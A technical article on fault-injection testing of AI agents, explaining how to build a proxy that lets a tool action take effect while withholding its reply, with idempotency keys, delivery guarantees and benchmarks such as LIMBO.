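# Testing AI agents by withholding the reply to an action that has already taken effect

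## Why can an agent not tell a lost reply from a lost request?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing a structured request that names the tool and fills in its parameters. The software around the model, called the harness, sends that request to an outside service, waits for the answer and adds it to the text the model reads next.

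Some tools only look things up, while others make lasting changes, such as charging a card, emailing a customer or installing a new version of a program on a company's servers. Programmers call these changes side effects, and the agent never observes them directly. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish the effect channel, through which a call changes the world, from the response channel, through which the agent learns of the change. Most agent software is written as if the response always reports the effect accurately. But a network can lose the response even though the call has taken effect, and the agent then has to choose its next step without knowing whether its last one happened.

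Researchers have begun to test for this by letting the action take effect, withholding the reply and watching what the agent does. Most of these studies are preprints from the second half of 2026 that use simulated services. The underlying problem is decades older, and its theory is much better established than the evidence on agents.

### One charge, three histories

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer 40 dollars, once, for an unpaid invoice. It calls the billing tool with the customer's name and the amount. The harness waits 30 seconds, receives no reply and returns a timeout error to the model. At least three different sequences of events can lead to that error. The clock times below are illustrative, but the 90-second delay in the last column comes from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which builds it into a set of simulated services for testing agents.

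| Second | The request never arrives | The reply never arrives | The request is still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harness sends the charge | Harness sends the charge | Harness sends the charge |
| 1 | Network drops the request | Service charges 40 dollars and replies | Service puts the request in a queue |
| 2 | Nothing | Network drops the reply | Nothing yet |
| 30 | Harness reports a timeout | Harness reports a timeout | Harness reports a timeout |
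| 90 | Nothing | Nothing | Service charges 40 dollars |
| Customer pays, if the agent stops at the timeout | 0 dollars | 40 dollars | 40 dollars |
| Customer pays, if the agent sends the charge again and that one succeeds | 40 dollars | 80 dollars | 80 dollars |

At second 30, the agent sees the same text in every column. It should send the charge again if the request never arrived, since stopping would leave the invoice unpaid, but it should stop if the reply was lost or the request is still in progress.

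Li calls two hidden outcomes s and s′ observation-equivalent for a response o if the response is equally likely under both, P(o | s) = P(o | s′), and if every query made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result in both.

Seeing the same timeout would be harmless if the same next step were safe in every case. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, states when it does harm. Γ(h) is what the agent sees after history h, and A(h) is the set of next steps that are safe after h. The agent cannot guarantee a safe step when Γ(h) = Γ(h′) but A(h) and A(h′) have no step in common. A more capable model may guess well which history is likelier, but since it sees the same timeout after either one, it will choose any given step with the same probability in both.

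The condition is not met if the billing service also offers a list of the customer's past charges, because reading the list is then a safe next step in all three columns and the sets overlap. Whether reading it helps the agent depends on what the list shows and how soon a new charge appears on it. Whether the agent is stuck therefore depends partly on what the service lets its callers see and do, which is why Wang argues that stronger reasoning alone cannot guarantee the right continuation.

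### Why more messages do not remove the doubt

More confirmations can't make both sides sure, even if the service acknowledges the charge, the agent acknowledges that acknowledgement, and so on. A puzzle known as the Two Generals problem explains why.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, give a version of the problem that they credit to the database researcher Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of a valley held by the enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger arrives. But A does not know that he arrived and will not march without knowing, so General B sends him back with an acknowledgement. B knows that A is waiting for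 the acknowledgement but cannot tell whether it got through, so A would have to acknowledge receiving it.

We can prove that this never ends by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack. Zero messages cannot be enough, because B would know nothing of the plan. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sent the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack even if the last message never came. Then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. *Common knowledge revisited* states the theorem that any correct protocol for the generals guarantees that neither of them ever attacks, even if every messenger gets through.

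An agent and a billing service have an easier problem than the two generals, because they need not act at the same moment and the agent can learn from a single reply whether its request took effect. As with the generals, though, whichever side sends the last message cannot know whether it arrived. No fixed number of confirmations can therefore guarantee that both sides end up sure of each other, and a timeout can occur at any of them.

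A better network does not help much either. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the example of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which returned a receipt for every message it delivered to a computer. The receipts were never very helpful to applications, because a computer can receive a message and crash before acting on it. An application needs a reply from the program at the far end saying whether it acted, and that reply has to cross the same network. The paper applies the same reasoning to duplicates. A network can filter out copies that it made itself, but when an application gives up waiting and sends its request again, the network has no grounds for dropping what is, at its level, a new message. Two charges of 40 dollars to one customer might be two purchases. Only the programs at the ends can identify the second request as a repeat,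 and only if something in the request marks it as one.

### What each delivery guarantee costs

Engineers deal with this problem by choosing which error to risk. Under an at-most-once policy, the caller sends the charge once and never repeats it. The customer will never pay the 40 dollars twice, but if the request was lost, the company is 40 dollars short and may not notice for some time.

An at-least-once policy repeats the charge until a reply arrives. In Dahlin's *Lecture N4*, a set of university lecture notes on operating systems, the sender attaches an identifier to the message, sets a timer, and resends the message whenever the timer runs out before an acknowledgement arrives. This ensures that the customer pays, but if two replies in a row are lost, the customer is charged three times and pays 120 dollars.

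The invoice must be charged exactly once, whatever the network does. The sender cannot guarantee this alone. The receiver has to remember which identifiers it has handled, drop the repeats, and keep that memory through a crash. Dahlin adds that the guarantee no longer holds once a machine may crash or give up, and the receiver may then have got the message zero times, once or many times. An agent that stops after one timeout has given up in this sense. Brooker (2014), writing about message queues that promise exactly-once processing, knew of no nice solution that covered all side effects and suspected that none exists. He considered idempotence the simplest approach that works well in practice.

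### Making a repeat harmless, or looking first

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Setting a customer's plan to "premium" is idempotent. Charging 40 dollars is not, but it becomes idempotent if the charge is for invoice 1042 and is skipped when it has already gone through. An idempotency key is a general way to achieve this. The caller sends an identifier with the request, and the service carries out requests with the same identifier only once.

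Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe. When a request repeats an earlier key, the service returns the original charge if the parameters match and rejects the request if they differ. Suppose the agent sends its first request with the key "invoice-1042" and repeats it with the same key at second 31. If the first request never arrived, the service has no record of the key and charges the card. If only the reply was lost, the service finds the key and returns the original charge. If the first request is still in the queue, the repeat charges the card, and the original does nothing when the service processes it at second 90. The customer pays 40 dollars once in all three cases, so the agent doesn't need to know which one occurred.

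The agent can also try to find out what happened by sending a query after the timeout, usually called a read-back. Wang distinguishes interfaces that let the caller tell the possible histories apart from interfaces that make one next step safe in all of them. A read-back is a way to tell the histories apart, and it is only as reliable as the answer it returns. Some queries are strongly consistent, which means that they reflect every change completed so far. Many are only eventually consistent. Mansoor and colleagues explain that under eventual consistency, every reader will see the latest value at some point after changes stop, but a reader who looks right after a change may get an old one. In Li's simulated mail service, for instance, a sent message can take up to two minutes to appear in the Sent folder.

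If the list of charges lagged in the same way, an agent that checked it at second 31 would find no charge in any of the three columns, and would probably conclude that it should charge the card again. Even without a lag, the list would show no charge at second 31 if the request were still waiting in the queue.

### Why clean failures miss the problem

Fault injection means making part of a system fail on purpose, at a chosen point, to see how whatever depends on it responds. The easiest faults to inject are clean ones, where the test returns an error such as "service unavailable" or "too many requests" and the requested action is not carried out.

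Retrying is always safe after a clean failure, where the action never took effect. Suppose one agent repeats every failed call without checking whether the charge went through, while another first reads the list of charges. Under clean failures, both end with a single charge of 40 dollars, and the careless agent takes fewer steps. Their totals differ only when the test carries out the charge and then reports a timeout. In that case the careless agent charges 80 dollars in total, while the careful one charges 40.

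Li reviews earlier benchmarks of how agents cope with tool failures and finds that they measure task completion under observable failures, and that none tracks whether a failed write took effect. One of them, ReliabilityBench, injects timeouts, but a timeout tests for this problem only if the test also controls and records whether the action took effect. If scoring considers only whether the task was completed, a duplicate action doesn't lower the score. Li's own benchmark is meant to fill this gap, which is some reason for caution, though the review also credits Mansoor and colleagues and two other concurrent projects with studying actions whose outcome is unknown.

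A fair test needs some timeouts where the action was carried out and some where the request was lost, all with the same error message. If the action were carried out behind every timeout, an agent that never repeats anything would pass perfectly, but it would leave invoices unpaid whenever a request was lost.

### When the caller is a language model

Ordinary software faces the same ambiguity, but it retries by resending a stored copy of the original request, including its idempotency key. A language model writes the second call anew from the text in its context, and nothing forces that call to match the first. The second email may be worded slightly differently, or the description on a charge may change from "Invoice 1042" to "Invoice 1042, second attempt".

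These small changes can undo the protections described above. A filter that blocks identical messages will let a reworded email through. A service with Stripe's rules will reject a request that reuses the old key with a different description, which protects the customer but gives the agent another error to interpret. Changing the key is worse, because the service will process the request as a new charge.

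In Li's records, some agents sent the first attempt without a key and added one only when they repeated it, so the service had nothing to match it against. A few changed the key for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, which turns a harmless repeat into a second charge. Among the repeats that Li examined for these errors, 56 followed a first attempt with no key and 2 used a changed key.

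Models can also handle a lost reply correctly without help. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, was posting a release announcement to the social network Mastodon. It built a key from the product's name, the version number and the platform. A key based on the purpose of an action is easy to write the same way twice. The post went out but the reply did not come back, so the agent posted again under the same key, which left only one announcement online.

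The harness can generate the key instead of the model, but then it has to detect repeated requests. The wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues place around each tool computes a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a rough time stamp. This works when the wrapper retries the request, because it still has the original request and its key. But if the model repeats a call to send an email and changes the wording, the wrapper computes a different key and the service sends a second email.

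## How do you build a proxy that lets the action happen and withholds the reply?

A test for lost replies needs a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service. For most of a run, the proxy forwards every call and returns every reply unchanged. On one call, which the tester picks in advance, it lets the service carry out the action but sends the agent a timeout instead of the confirmation.

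### The steps, in order

Wang breaks the fault down into five events. In the example of the 40-dollar charge, the billing service accepts the request, starts working on it, commits the charge and generates a reply, and then the test drops the reply. Committing the charge makes it permanent, even if the service crashes a moment later. A proxy that steps in too early produces a different fault. If it drops the request before the service accepts it, the customer is never charged. If it reports a timeout while the service is still working, the charge may go through after the agent has looked for it.

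The pseudocode below produces the five events in this order. It also has a branch for a control run, in which the request never reaches the service.

```
accepted = 0
fired = false

on each tool call:
    if fired, or tool is not "create_charge", or customer is not "C-17":
        forward the call, return the reply, stop here
    if the service would reject the call:
        forward the call, return the real error, stop here
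    accepted = accepted + 1
    if accepted < n:
        forward the call, return the reply, stop here

    fired = true
    if this run loses the reply:
        forward the call and keep the reply
        wait until the effect ledger contains the charge
        write receipt: "charge committed, reply dropped"
    else:
        write receipt: "request dropped, nothing committed"
    wait until 30 seconds after the call arrived
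    return "timeout"
```

The tester picks the call by its tool, its arguments and its position. Position alone is not enough because models may make the same calls in different orders. If the task is to bill three customers, one model may start with customer C-17 and another may bill that customer last, so "the second charge" could be a different charge for each model. LIMBO, Li's benchmark, attaches a fault to the nth call that matches both a tool and a filter on its arguments. Some models send several calls at once, so the proxy should handle them one at a time. Otherwise, two charges might both count as the nth.

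After forwarding the call, the proxy waits until the charge appears in the effect ledger, which is the test's own record of every side effect that took place and which the agent cannot read. A reply from the service is weaker evidence that the charge took place, because some services reply as soon as they have queued a request. The tester also has to decide what counts as the effect. In LIMBO, a deployment starts out queued and takes about a minute to succeed, but the effect to look for is the creation of the run, because a second call would create a second run.

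The receipt is a log line in which the proxy records what it did to a call and when. The ledger cannot replace it, because a charge looks the same there whether or not the agent received the reply.

### Where the proxy can sit

A tool call passes through several layers, and a tester can intervene at any of them. The model writes the call, and the harness passes it to the tool's code. That code often uses a client library, a ready-made package for communicating with a particular service, to send the request over the network.

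A network proxy sits between the client library and the service. This setup tests the largest share of the real software, since the tool's code, the library and the connection are all the ones the company will use. But the proxy handles web requests rather than tool calls, so the tester must work out which address and content correspond to "charge customer C-17". If the connection is encrypted, the proxy must also decrypt it to pick out one request.

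Another option is to intervene where the harness requests the tool. Many harnesses call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The harness sends the MCP server a "tools/list" message to list the available tools and a "tools/call" message to use one. A test built as an MCP server receives the tool's name and arguments directly, and it works with any agent that supports MCP, without modification. However, it leaves out the real tool's client library and any retries the library would have made.

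The simplest option is a wrapper, a function that surrounds the tool's code inside the agent program. It receives the tool name and arguments, but the tester has to write it for a specific framework. The wrapper returns an error in place of the tool's reply without breaking any connection, so it does not test how the software below it reacts to a broken connection.

Wang describes a July 2026 revision of MCP with an extension called Tasks, which gives the caller a lasting handle for a long operation so that it can check the status later. If the agent already has the handle when the proxy drops the final result, it can still check the status. To test a lost acknowledgement in that case, the proxy would have to drop the earlier reply that contains the handle.

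### Four ways to withhold a reply

The proxy can send nothing until the caller times out, close the connection, return an error of its own, or send only part of the reply.

| Method | What the caller receives | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing, until its own timer runs out | Closest to a lost reply, and the harness writes the error itself | Each run takes as long as the timer |
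| Closed connection | A connection error | Fast | The library may reconnect and resend before the model learns of it |
| Gateway error | An error such as HTTP 504, "gateway timeout" | Fast, and the tester controls the wording | The agent may read the error as proof of failure |
| Truncated body | The beginning of the real reply | Tests whether the agent uses partial evidence | The part that arrives may reveal the outcome |

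These methods can produce different results. Li's agents repeated an action more often after a misleading HTTP 500, a general server error, than after a timeout, although the service had carried out the action in both cases. Testers should therefore not report a result for one kind of error as a result for lost replies in general.

Truncating the reply is the least suitable method for a fair test, because a web reply begins with a status code that shows whether the request succeeded. agnt's *Chaos Engineering*, the manual of a proxy for testing web pages, describes a rule that cuts the connection after a chosen share of the reply's body. An agent might then see "200 OK" and half of a charge number, and reasonably conclude that the charge went through. A service that reports its results correctly would not send the same fragment if it had not charged the card, so the tester has no matching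 control run in which the charge didn't happen.

Silence is the best choice for most purposes if the tester has time to wait for the timeouts. A thousand consecutive runs with a 30-second timeout add more than eight hours of waiting, which is a good reason to simulate the clock.

### How the test can go wrong

Some servers abandon a request when the caller disconnects. Suppose the harness times out after 30 seconds but the billing service takes 40. If the proxy passes the disconnection on, the service may cancel the charge, so the run loses the charge as well as the reply. The proxy should therefore keep its own connection to the service open until it has read the complete reply, even if the agent's side disconnects. It should also log the time of the commit. If the charge commits at second 40 but the agent was told of the timeout at second 30, the run should be counted as a late commit rather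 than a lost reply.

A subtler problem is that many client libraries retry failed requests on their own. To imitate this, Li built a condition that silently retries timeouts, server errors and "too many requests" responses up to three times, with growing pauses in between. If the proxy drops only the reply to the first charge, the library sends the charge again, and the service charges another 40 dollars and replies normally. The model receives one successful reply, but the ledger contains two charges. A careless tester would blame the model for the second charge, even though the library retried without giving the model a choice.

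The tester can detect the library's automatic retries by comparing the number of calls the model wrote with the number of requests the service received. Wang logs four actions separately: resending a message, continuing an existing operation, starting the action anew, and checking what happened. Two agents may both send another request after a timeout even though only one of them has started a second charge. The tester can switch off the library's retries to study the model alone, or leave them on to study the whole product, as long as the report states which.

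A malformed request can use up the planned fault without any action taking effect. Li's billing tool takes amounts in whole cents, so the agent should write a $40 charge as 4000. If it writes "40.00", the service rejects the request. A simple proxy would replace the rejection with a timeout, and the tester would record a lost reply to a charge that never took place. In LIMBO, the agent receives the real error, and the proxy holds the fault for the next matching call.

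In the control run, the request never reaches the service, so to apply this rule the tester has to work out whether the service would have accepted it. This is easy in a simulation. With a real service, the tester could send the request to a disposable copy and check the reply.

The wording of the error can also reveal the test. kgateway's *Fault injection* shows that when the gateway deliberately aborts a request, it returns an ordinary "503 Service Unavailable" followed by the words "fault filter abort". Those words show that the failure was injected, and a model that reads them may well infer that the request never reached the service. Timing can also reveal whether the action took effect, if the proxy waits 30 seconds when it loses the reply but returns the error immediately when it loses the request.

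A coding agent, or any other agent that can read files or run commands, might also find out about the fault by opening the fault plan if it is in a folder on the same machine. Li starts each run of a commercial harness in an empty folder with fresh settings, and keeps the fault plan and the ledger inside the program that runs the experiment.

### The run in which nothing happened

A fair test also needs timeouts in which the action never happened, and the strongest way to provide them is to run each test as a pair. Both runs have the same task, customers, fault position and error. In one run, the service charges the card and the test drops the reply, while in the other, the test drops the request, so the card is never charged.

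To pass both runs, an agent has to find out whether the action took effect or make repeating it harmless. An agent that always repeats the action, or never does, will fail at least one run.

Li took this design from Sun (2026), who built such pairs for 81 software engineering tasks. In LIMBO, the response is byte-for-byte identical in both runs, and the simulated clock advances by the same amount.

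The tester can check for leaks by comparing the agent's first action after the timeout in the two runs. If something revealed the outcome, agents would act differently. But language models vary even when nothing changes, so the tester also needs to measure how often repeated runs of the same situation match. Li found that the first action matched in 87% of 136 pairs with different hidden outcomes, while two runs of the same situation matched in 82% of 272 cases. The agents were no less consistent across the two outcomes than across repeats of the same situation. A test that randomly shuffled the outcome labels also found no significant difference for any model. With 136 pairs, a small leak could still have gone unnoticed, but a phrase like "fault filter abort" would probably have caused a detectable difference.

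### Which existing tools can do this?

Most ready-made fault injectors come from web service testing, where engineers mainly want to know whether an application survives an outage. Several inject the fault before they forward the request, so they need extra code to withhold only the reply.

Envoy, a widely used proxy for traffic between services, is one of these. According to Envoy's *Fault Injection*, its fault filter can delay a request or abort it with a chosen error code. The filter must come before all others, including the router that sends the request on, so an aborted charge never reaches the billing service. Envoy can also limit the speed of the response, but the slowest setting is one kibibyte per second, so a 500-byte confirmation would still arrive in about half a second.

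agentgateway is a similar proxy with support for MCP. As agentgateway's *Fault injection* explains, it adds its delay before forwarding and counts the delay towards the request's time limit. A 60-second delay with a 30-second limit therefore produces a timeout behind which nothing happened. That is no use for losing a reply, but it is what the control run needs.

Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, injects faults through a wrapper around the tools. Its *Chaos Testing* page lists four simulated failures, including a timeout and a network error, but all four cancel the call, so repeating it is always safe. Three other effects let the tool run but shorten, remove or garble parts of its reply, so the agent receives a damaged answer instead of the timeout this test requires. The framework also emits an event after each tool call, which a tester could probably use to replace the whole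 reply with a timeout error.

Toxiproxy, which works on network connections, can lose a reply. Shopify's *Toxiproxy* describes how to interfere with each direction separately. If the tester blocks only the direction from server to client, the charge goes out and the confirmation does not come back. But Toxiproxy cannot identify a tool call or its arguments, or detect whether the service has committed anything, so the tester would have to switch the fault on just before the right call and check the ledger separately. One setting keeps the connection open and holds the data until the tester removes the fault. Removing it while the harness is still waiting would deliver the reply late instead of losing it.

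mitmproxy is the closest fit among the network tools because testers can write their own scripts for it. mitmproxy's *Event Hooks* lists a point at which a script can act once the proxy has read the full response, which is when the test should drop it. A user named ppsun, in *Discard a response that satisfies a specific criteria?*, asked on the project's forum how to discard the responses from one website, and the answer was to call a function named "flow.kill()" on them. The script can also change the response, for example into a gateway error. One setting defeats all this. If the proxy streams responses, it passes the body on as it arrives, and the script runs only after the caller has already received it.

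AgentBreak is a proxy made for agents that can intercept requests to MCP tools and to the language model. AgentBreak's *How It Works* defines a timeout as a request that never completes, which leaves open whether the service receives the request first. A tester can find out by sending one charge and checking the service's records. AgentBreak also has a mode that makes up responses without a service, so there is no charge to duplicate. AgentBreak counts repeated requests only if their content is identical, so it would miss a second email with different wording.

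| Tool | Can it single out one tool call? | Can it lose the reply after the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Envoy | By destination and request headers | No |
| agentgateway | By a rule evaluated for each request | No, but it can supply the control run |
| Strands Agents | By tool name | Not with the built-in effects |
| Toxiproxy | No, it affects whole connections | Yes, without knowing whether anything was committed |
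| mitmproxy | Yes, with a script | Yes, with a script and streaming off |
| AgentBreak | Through its rules file | Check before relying on it |

None of these tools keeps an effect ledger. Even with mitmproxy, the tester has to write the code that counts accepted calls, confirms the commit and produces a matching control run.

### LIMBO, a complete implementation

Li avoided many of these difficulties by simulating the services as well as the fault. LIMBO's six simulated services differ in how much they help an agent that is unsure what happened.

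| Service | Actions | Idempotency key | How the agent can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Publish a post | On Mastodon only | List of posts, up to 3 minutes behind on Weibo and missing for X |
| Billing | Charge or refund a customer | For charges | List of charges, always current |
| Tickets | Create a ticket, comment, change the status | No | List of recent tickets, always current; search, up to 2 minutes behind |
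| Email | Send a message | No | Sent folder, up to 2 minutes behind |
| Database | Insert or update rows | No | Query, always current |
| Deployment | Install a version of a program | No | List of runs, always current |

Some of these actions are harmless to repeat even without a key. For example, trying to refund the same charge a second time only returns an error. Eleven kinds of action are not harmless to repeat, and two of those accept a key.

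The agent's tasks come from twelve templates. In one, the agent bills two or three customers for an invoice and notifies the finance team. In another, it announces a release on two social networks, opens a ticket with links to the posts and emails a summary. The longest has about ten actions across five services. LIMBO fills in the names, amounts and versions for each run, and the task specifies what should exist at the end, such as exactly one post with the version number on each network. Each template lists the actions that can be given a fault, 34 or 35 in total, and Li tests them with twelve kinds of fault and with fault-free controls.

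Time in LIMBO is simulated. The agent has a tool that moves the clock forward by up to 15 minutes. It can also ask a simulated colleague, who looks up what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. Nobody has to wait in real time, so it is practical to test delays of up to two hours, and every model faces the same delay in the same situation. However, the timeout seems to reach the harness as an ordinary tool result, in which case LIMBO cannot be used to test how a harness behaves when its own timer runs out.

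To connect a harness, Li uses a small MCP server that only forwards "tools/list" and "tools/call" messages to the simulation. Li ran three commercial or publicly available harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI) against it, along with a minimal one that Li wrote. If the agent never attempts the action that triggers a fault, Li excludes the run from that fault's results. Li separately reports how often the fault fired.

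A result of zero duplicates means little if the test has never been shown to detect one, so it makes sense to run the test on scripts whose behaviour is known before using it on a model. Li wrote 31 automated tests for this purpose. One script repeats every failed action and should cause duplicates only where the original action took effect. Another always repeats with the same key and should never cause any. Wang similarly checked each measure against cases with a known violation and cases without one.

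Li's services are simulations that follow the published conventions of real services. They show how an agent acts under a given fault, but not how often real services lose replies.

### Why every fault needs a receipt

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows how damaging it can be to leave receipts out. Xu tested the software that carries out an agent's actions, using recorded model responses so that every version of the software received the same requests. The study ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. In 500 of the trials on each system, Xu let the action take effect, then dropped or delayed the reply.

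The test had not logged whether it dropped or delayed each reply. A delayed reply may still reach the software and show whether the action had taken effect, so the software can behave differently than it would if the reply were dropped. Xu could not verify afterwards which had happened in any of the 500 trials and classified the fault in all of them as unknown. As a result, a third of the planned pairs were missing from the main comparisons of repeated actions.

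Xu then added receipts to the test and ran a supplement of 500 trials per operating system, using the same requests and the same software under test. On Linux, the receipts confirmed the fault in all 500 trials. On Windows, one trial timed out during startup, leaving 499 results. Xu planned the supplement after seeing the original results, so it is weaker evidence than a study planned in advance, and the paper reports the two sets of results separately.

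Xu's test sends and records receipts while handling the fault, which may slightly change the timing it is meant to control. When a receipt is missing, either the fault or the logging may have failed, so Xu treats the trial as unknown and does not count it as one in which the fault occurred.

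## Which interruptions are worth testing?

A proxy that can withhold one reply can also produce many other faults, and each fault adds runs to the test. To choose between them, a tester needs to know, for each fault, what the agent sees, what really happened, and whether a query can reveal it.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, distinguish an action's actual outcome from the information the agent's software has about it. A charge either took effect or did not, and "unknown" means only that the software lacks confirmation either way. They list three mistakes that can follow from an unknown outcome. The agent may charge the customer twice, leave the invoice unpaid, or issue a refund to be safe and return money the customer never paid.

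Whether a query can help depends on the service. Trofimov and Novikov point out that uncertainty about the outcome of an ordinary database transaction is temporary, because the participating systems run a recovery protocol that resolves it. An outside tool runs no such protocol, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers a way to check it or to repeat the action safely.

The table below describes nineteen interruptions in these terms. The first twelve come from LIMBO, the next five from Xu's tests of agent software, and the last two from Mansoor and colleagues.

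| Fault | What the agent or its software sees | What really happened | Can a query reveal it? | Correct recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Timeout | Nothing | Only if the request cannot still be in progress | Check, then repeat |
| Lost reply | Timeout | The action took effect | Yes | Check, then stop |
| Late commit, fixed delay | Timeout | The action takes effect 90 seconds after the request | Not until it takes effect | Repeat with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
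| Late commit, variable delay | Timeout | The action takes effect 40 seconds to 2 hours later | Not until it takes effect | Repeat with the same key |
| Error before the effect | HTTP 500 | Nothing | Yes | Check, then repeat |
| Misleading error | HTTP 500 | The action took effect | Yes | Check, then stop |
| Partial batch | Timeout | The first half took effect | Yes | Check, then add only what is missing |
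| Redelivery | Success | The action took effect twice | Yes, but nothing prompts a check | Send a key with the first request |
| Brief unavailability | HTTP 503, "retry later" | Nothing | No need | Retry |
| Rate limit | HTTP 429 with a waiting time | Nothing | No need | Wait, then retry |
| Outage | HTTP 503 every time | Nothing | No need | Stop and report |
| Renamed field | HTTP 400 | Nothing | No need | Correct the request |
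| Crash after reserving the action | A log entry marked "reserved" | Nothing | Yes | Check, then send |
| Crash before the effect | A log entry marked "in flight" | Nothing | Yes | Check, then send again |
| Crash after the effect | A log entry marked "in flight" | The action took effect | Yes | Check, then record it as done |
| Replay | A request it has already handled | The action took effect earlier | Yes | Return the earlier result |
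| Pause | A gap in time | Depends on when the pause began | Yes | Check before continuing |
| Stale read | A list without the new item | The action took effect | Only after the lag | Wait out the lag, then check again |
| Conflicting write | A conflict error | Nothing, because someone else changed the record | Yes | Read the record again, then decide |

### Four timeouts that look the same

The recovery column applies only when someone knows what happened. An agent facing a timeout doesn't know, so it needs one procedure that works for all four kinds of interruption. If the service accepts keys, the agent can repeat the request with its original key in every case. Without keys, it has to check whether the request took effect before repeating it. This works after a lost request, but if the original request is still in progress when the agent checks, the customer is charged twice.

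An agent that always checks whether the action took effect, and repeats it if not, would get full marks on a test that contains only lost requests and lost replies. Timeouts caused by late commits are worth adding because this procedure fails on them.

Li builds them in two versions. In one, the action always takes effect 90 seconds after the request. This is simple to interpret, but an agent that happens to wait two minutes before checking will usually pass. The other version draws the delay D from a range of 40 seconds to 2 hours, on a logarithmic scale, so that a delay of one to two minutes is as likely as a delay of one to two hours. For a time t in seconds within that range,

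P(D ≤ t) = ln(t/40) / ln(180).

Half of the delays are shorter than about nine minutes, but roughly 13% are longer than an hour, so a short wait won't cover all of them.

LIMBO also completes any request that is still in progress when the agent finishes. A tester who leaves this step out will miss duplicates. For example, an agent might repeat a charge at second 35 and report success at second 50. If the test ended then, the original charge would never appear in the effect ledger, and the agent would seem to have charged the customer once.

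### Misleading errors, partial batches and redelivery

LIMBO includes an HTTP 500 error that occurs before the action takes effect and one that occurs after, and the agent receives the same reply in both cases. These cases are worth testing separately from timeouts because an agent that checks the action's outcome after a timeout may not do so after an explicit error.

When a batch is only partly completed, retrying it and stopping are both wrong. Suppose an agent tries to insert six rows into a database, and the request times out after the service has written three. Resending the whole batch duplicates three rows, and stopping leaves three missing. The agent has to read the table and add only the missing rows.

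Mansoor and colleagues describe a harder version, in which the service applies part of the change but returns HTTP 200, the code for success, so nothing prompts the agent to check. Even if the agent does check, looking only for the affected record may not reveal the error. In their invoice task, for example, a row may exist but lack its amount, so the check looks for the row and also compares the invoice number and amount.

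Under redelivery, the agent sends one charge request, the network delivers it twice, and the agent receives an ordinary confirmation. The list of charges would show both, but the agent has no reason to check it. Even if it did and refunded one charge, the customer would still have paid twice in the meantime. Only an idempotency key on the original request prevents this, so redelivery tests whether an agent sends keys before anything has gone wrong. If the tool doesn't accept keys, the agent cannot pass, and its failure reflects a limitation of the tool.

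### Clear failures as controls

In four of LIMBO's faults, the action has not taken effect and the error contains enough information for the agent to act on. After a single 503 ("service unavailable"), the agent should try again. If the 503s continue, it should stop and report the problem. After a 429 ("too many requests"), it should wait for the stated time before trying again. If a field has a new name, it should correct the request.

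These controls distinguish a careful agent from one that hands every error to a person. The latter would never duplicate a charge after a lost reply, but it would also interrupt someone over a rate limit that clears by itself.

### When the agent's own process stops

The agent keeps running during all of these faults, but Xu also interrupts the software that carries out the agent's actions. Before sending an action, this software reserves an entry for it in a log on disk and then marks the entry "in flight". It marks the action complete after storing the result. After a crash, the restarted software has to work out what happened from this log and from the service.

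Xu crashes the software at three points: just after the reservation, before anything is sent; while the action is in flight but before it takes effect; and after it takes effect but before the software records it. The last two crashes should leave the same log entry for an unfinished action, although the action took effect only in the last case. They form a pair like the lost request and the lost reply, and the restarted software cannot tell them apart without querying the service. Xu's full version queries the service and leaves the action unresolved if the service returns no clear answer.

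A test that counts only duplicates would miss some of the damage. Xu also counts lost effects, where the software reports an action as complete although it never happened, and orphaned effects, where the action happened but the log has no final entry for it.

In a replay, the software receives a request it has already handled. It should return the earlier result if the action is complete and report an ambiguous outcome if it is not. Xu also pauses the process, then either resumes it or stops it for good, to see whether the software recovers and whether it wrongly blocks legitimate actions. The remaining faults in Xu's tests are lost or delayed replies, invalid permissions, failures to save evidence or record completion, and tampering with the evidence.

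A tester who replaces Xu's recorded responses with a live model would also need to note how much of the conversation the harness restores after a crash. A model that has lost its context may have no record of trying to charge the customer.

### Stale reads and conflicting writes

A stale read affects the query instead of the action, so it does harm mainly when an agent relies on the query to settle a doubt. Mansoor and colleagues inject stale reads at random, so some occur in runs where the agent has no doubt to settle. LIMBO's services with a built-in lag suit a small test better, because running the timeout pair on one of them covers stale reads without a separate fault.

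Conflicting writes arise when several agents or people change the same record. Mansoor and colleagues describe a case where an agent reads a record, another process changes it, and the agent's own change fails because it relied on the old version. The error is accurate, but an agent that just repeats the action could overwrite the other change. It should instead read the record again and decide whether its action still makes sense.

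Trofimov and Novikov describe a case with no error, in which two coding agents start from the same copy of shared work and publish incompatible updates. Both updates succeed, and the final result may depend on which arrived last. Neither agent can learn about the conflict from the reply it receives, so the service has to check versions or control the order of changes.

### What broader test suites inject

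Several other test suites inject a wider range of failures, but none of those below records whether a failed write took effect.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects timeouts, dropped connections, rate limits, partial or empty responses, outdated data and format changes. For faults that a retry can fix, including timeouts, the benchmark returns an error without running the tool. Agents passed 98.75% of the 80 runs in which timeouts were the only fault. Gupta concludes that they handle temporary timeouts well, but none of these timeouts came after an action had taken effect.

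For other faults, ReliabilityBench runs the tool and changes its response, so an action could take effect without the agent knowing. But the benchmark checks only the final state. In its sample calendar task, each date and time holds one meeting, so booking the same meeting a second time would not change the calendar.

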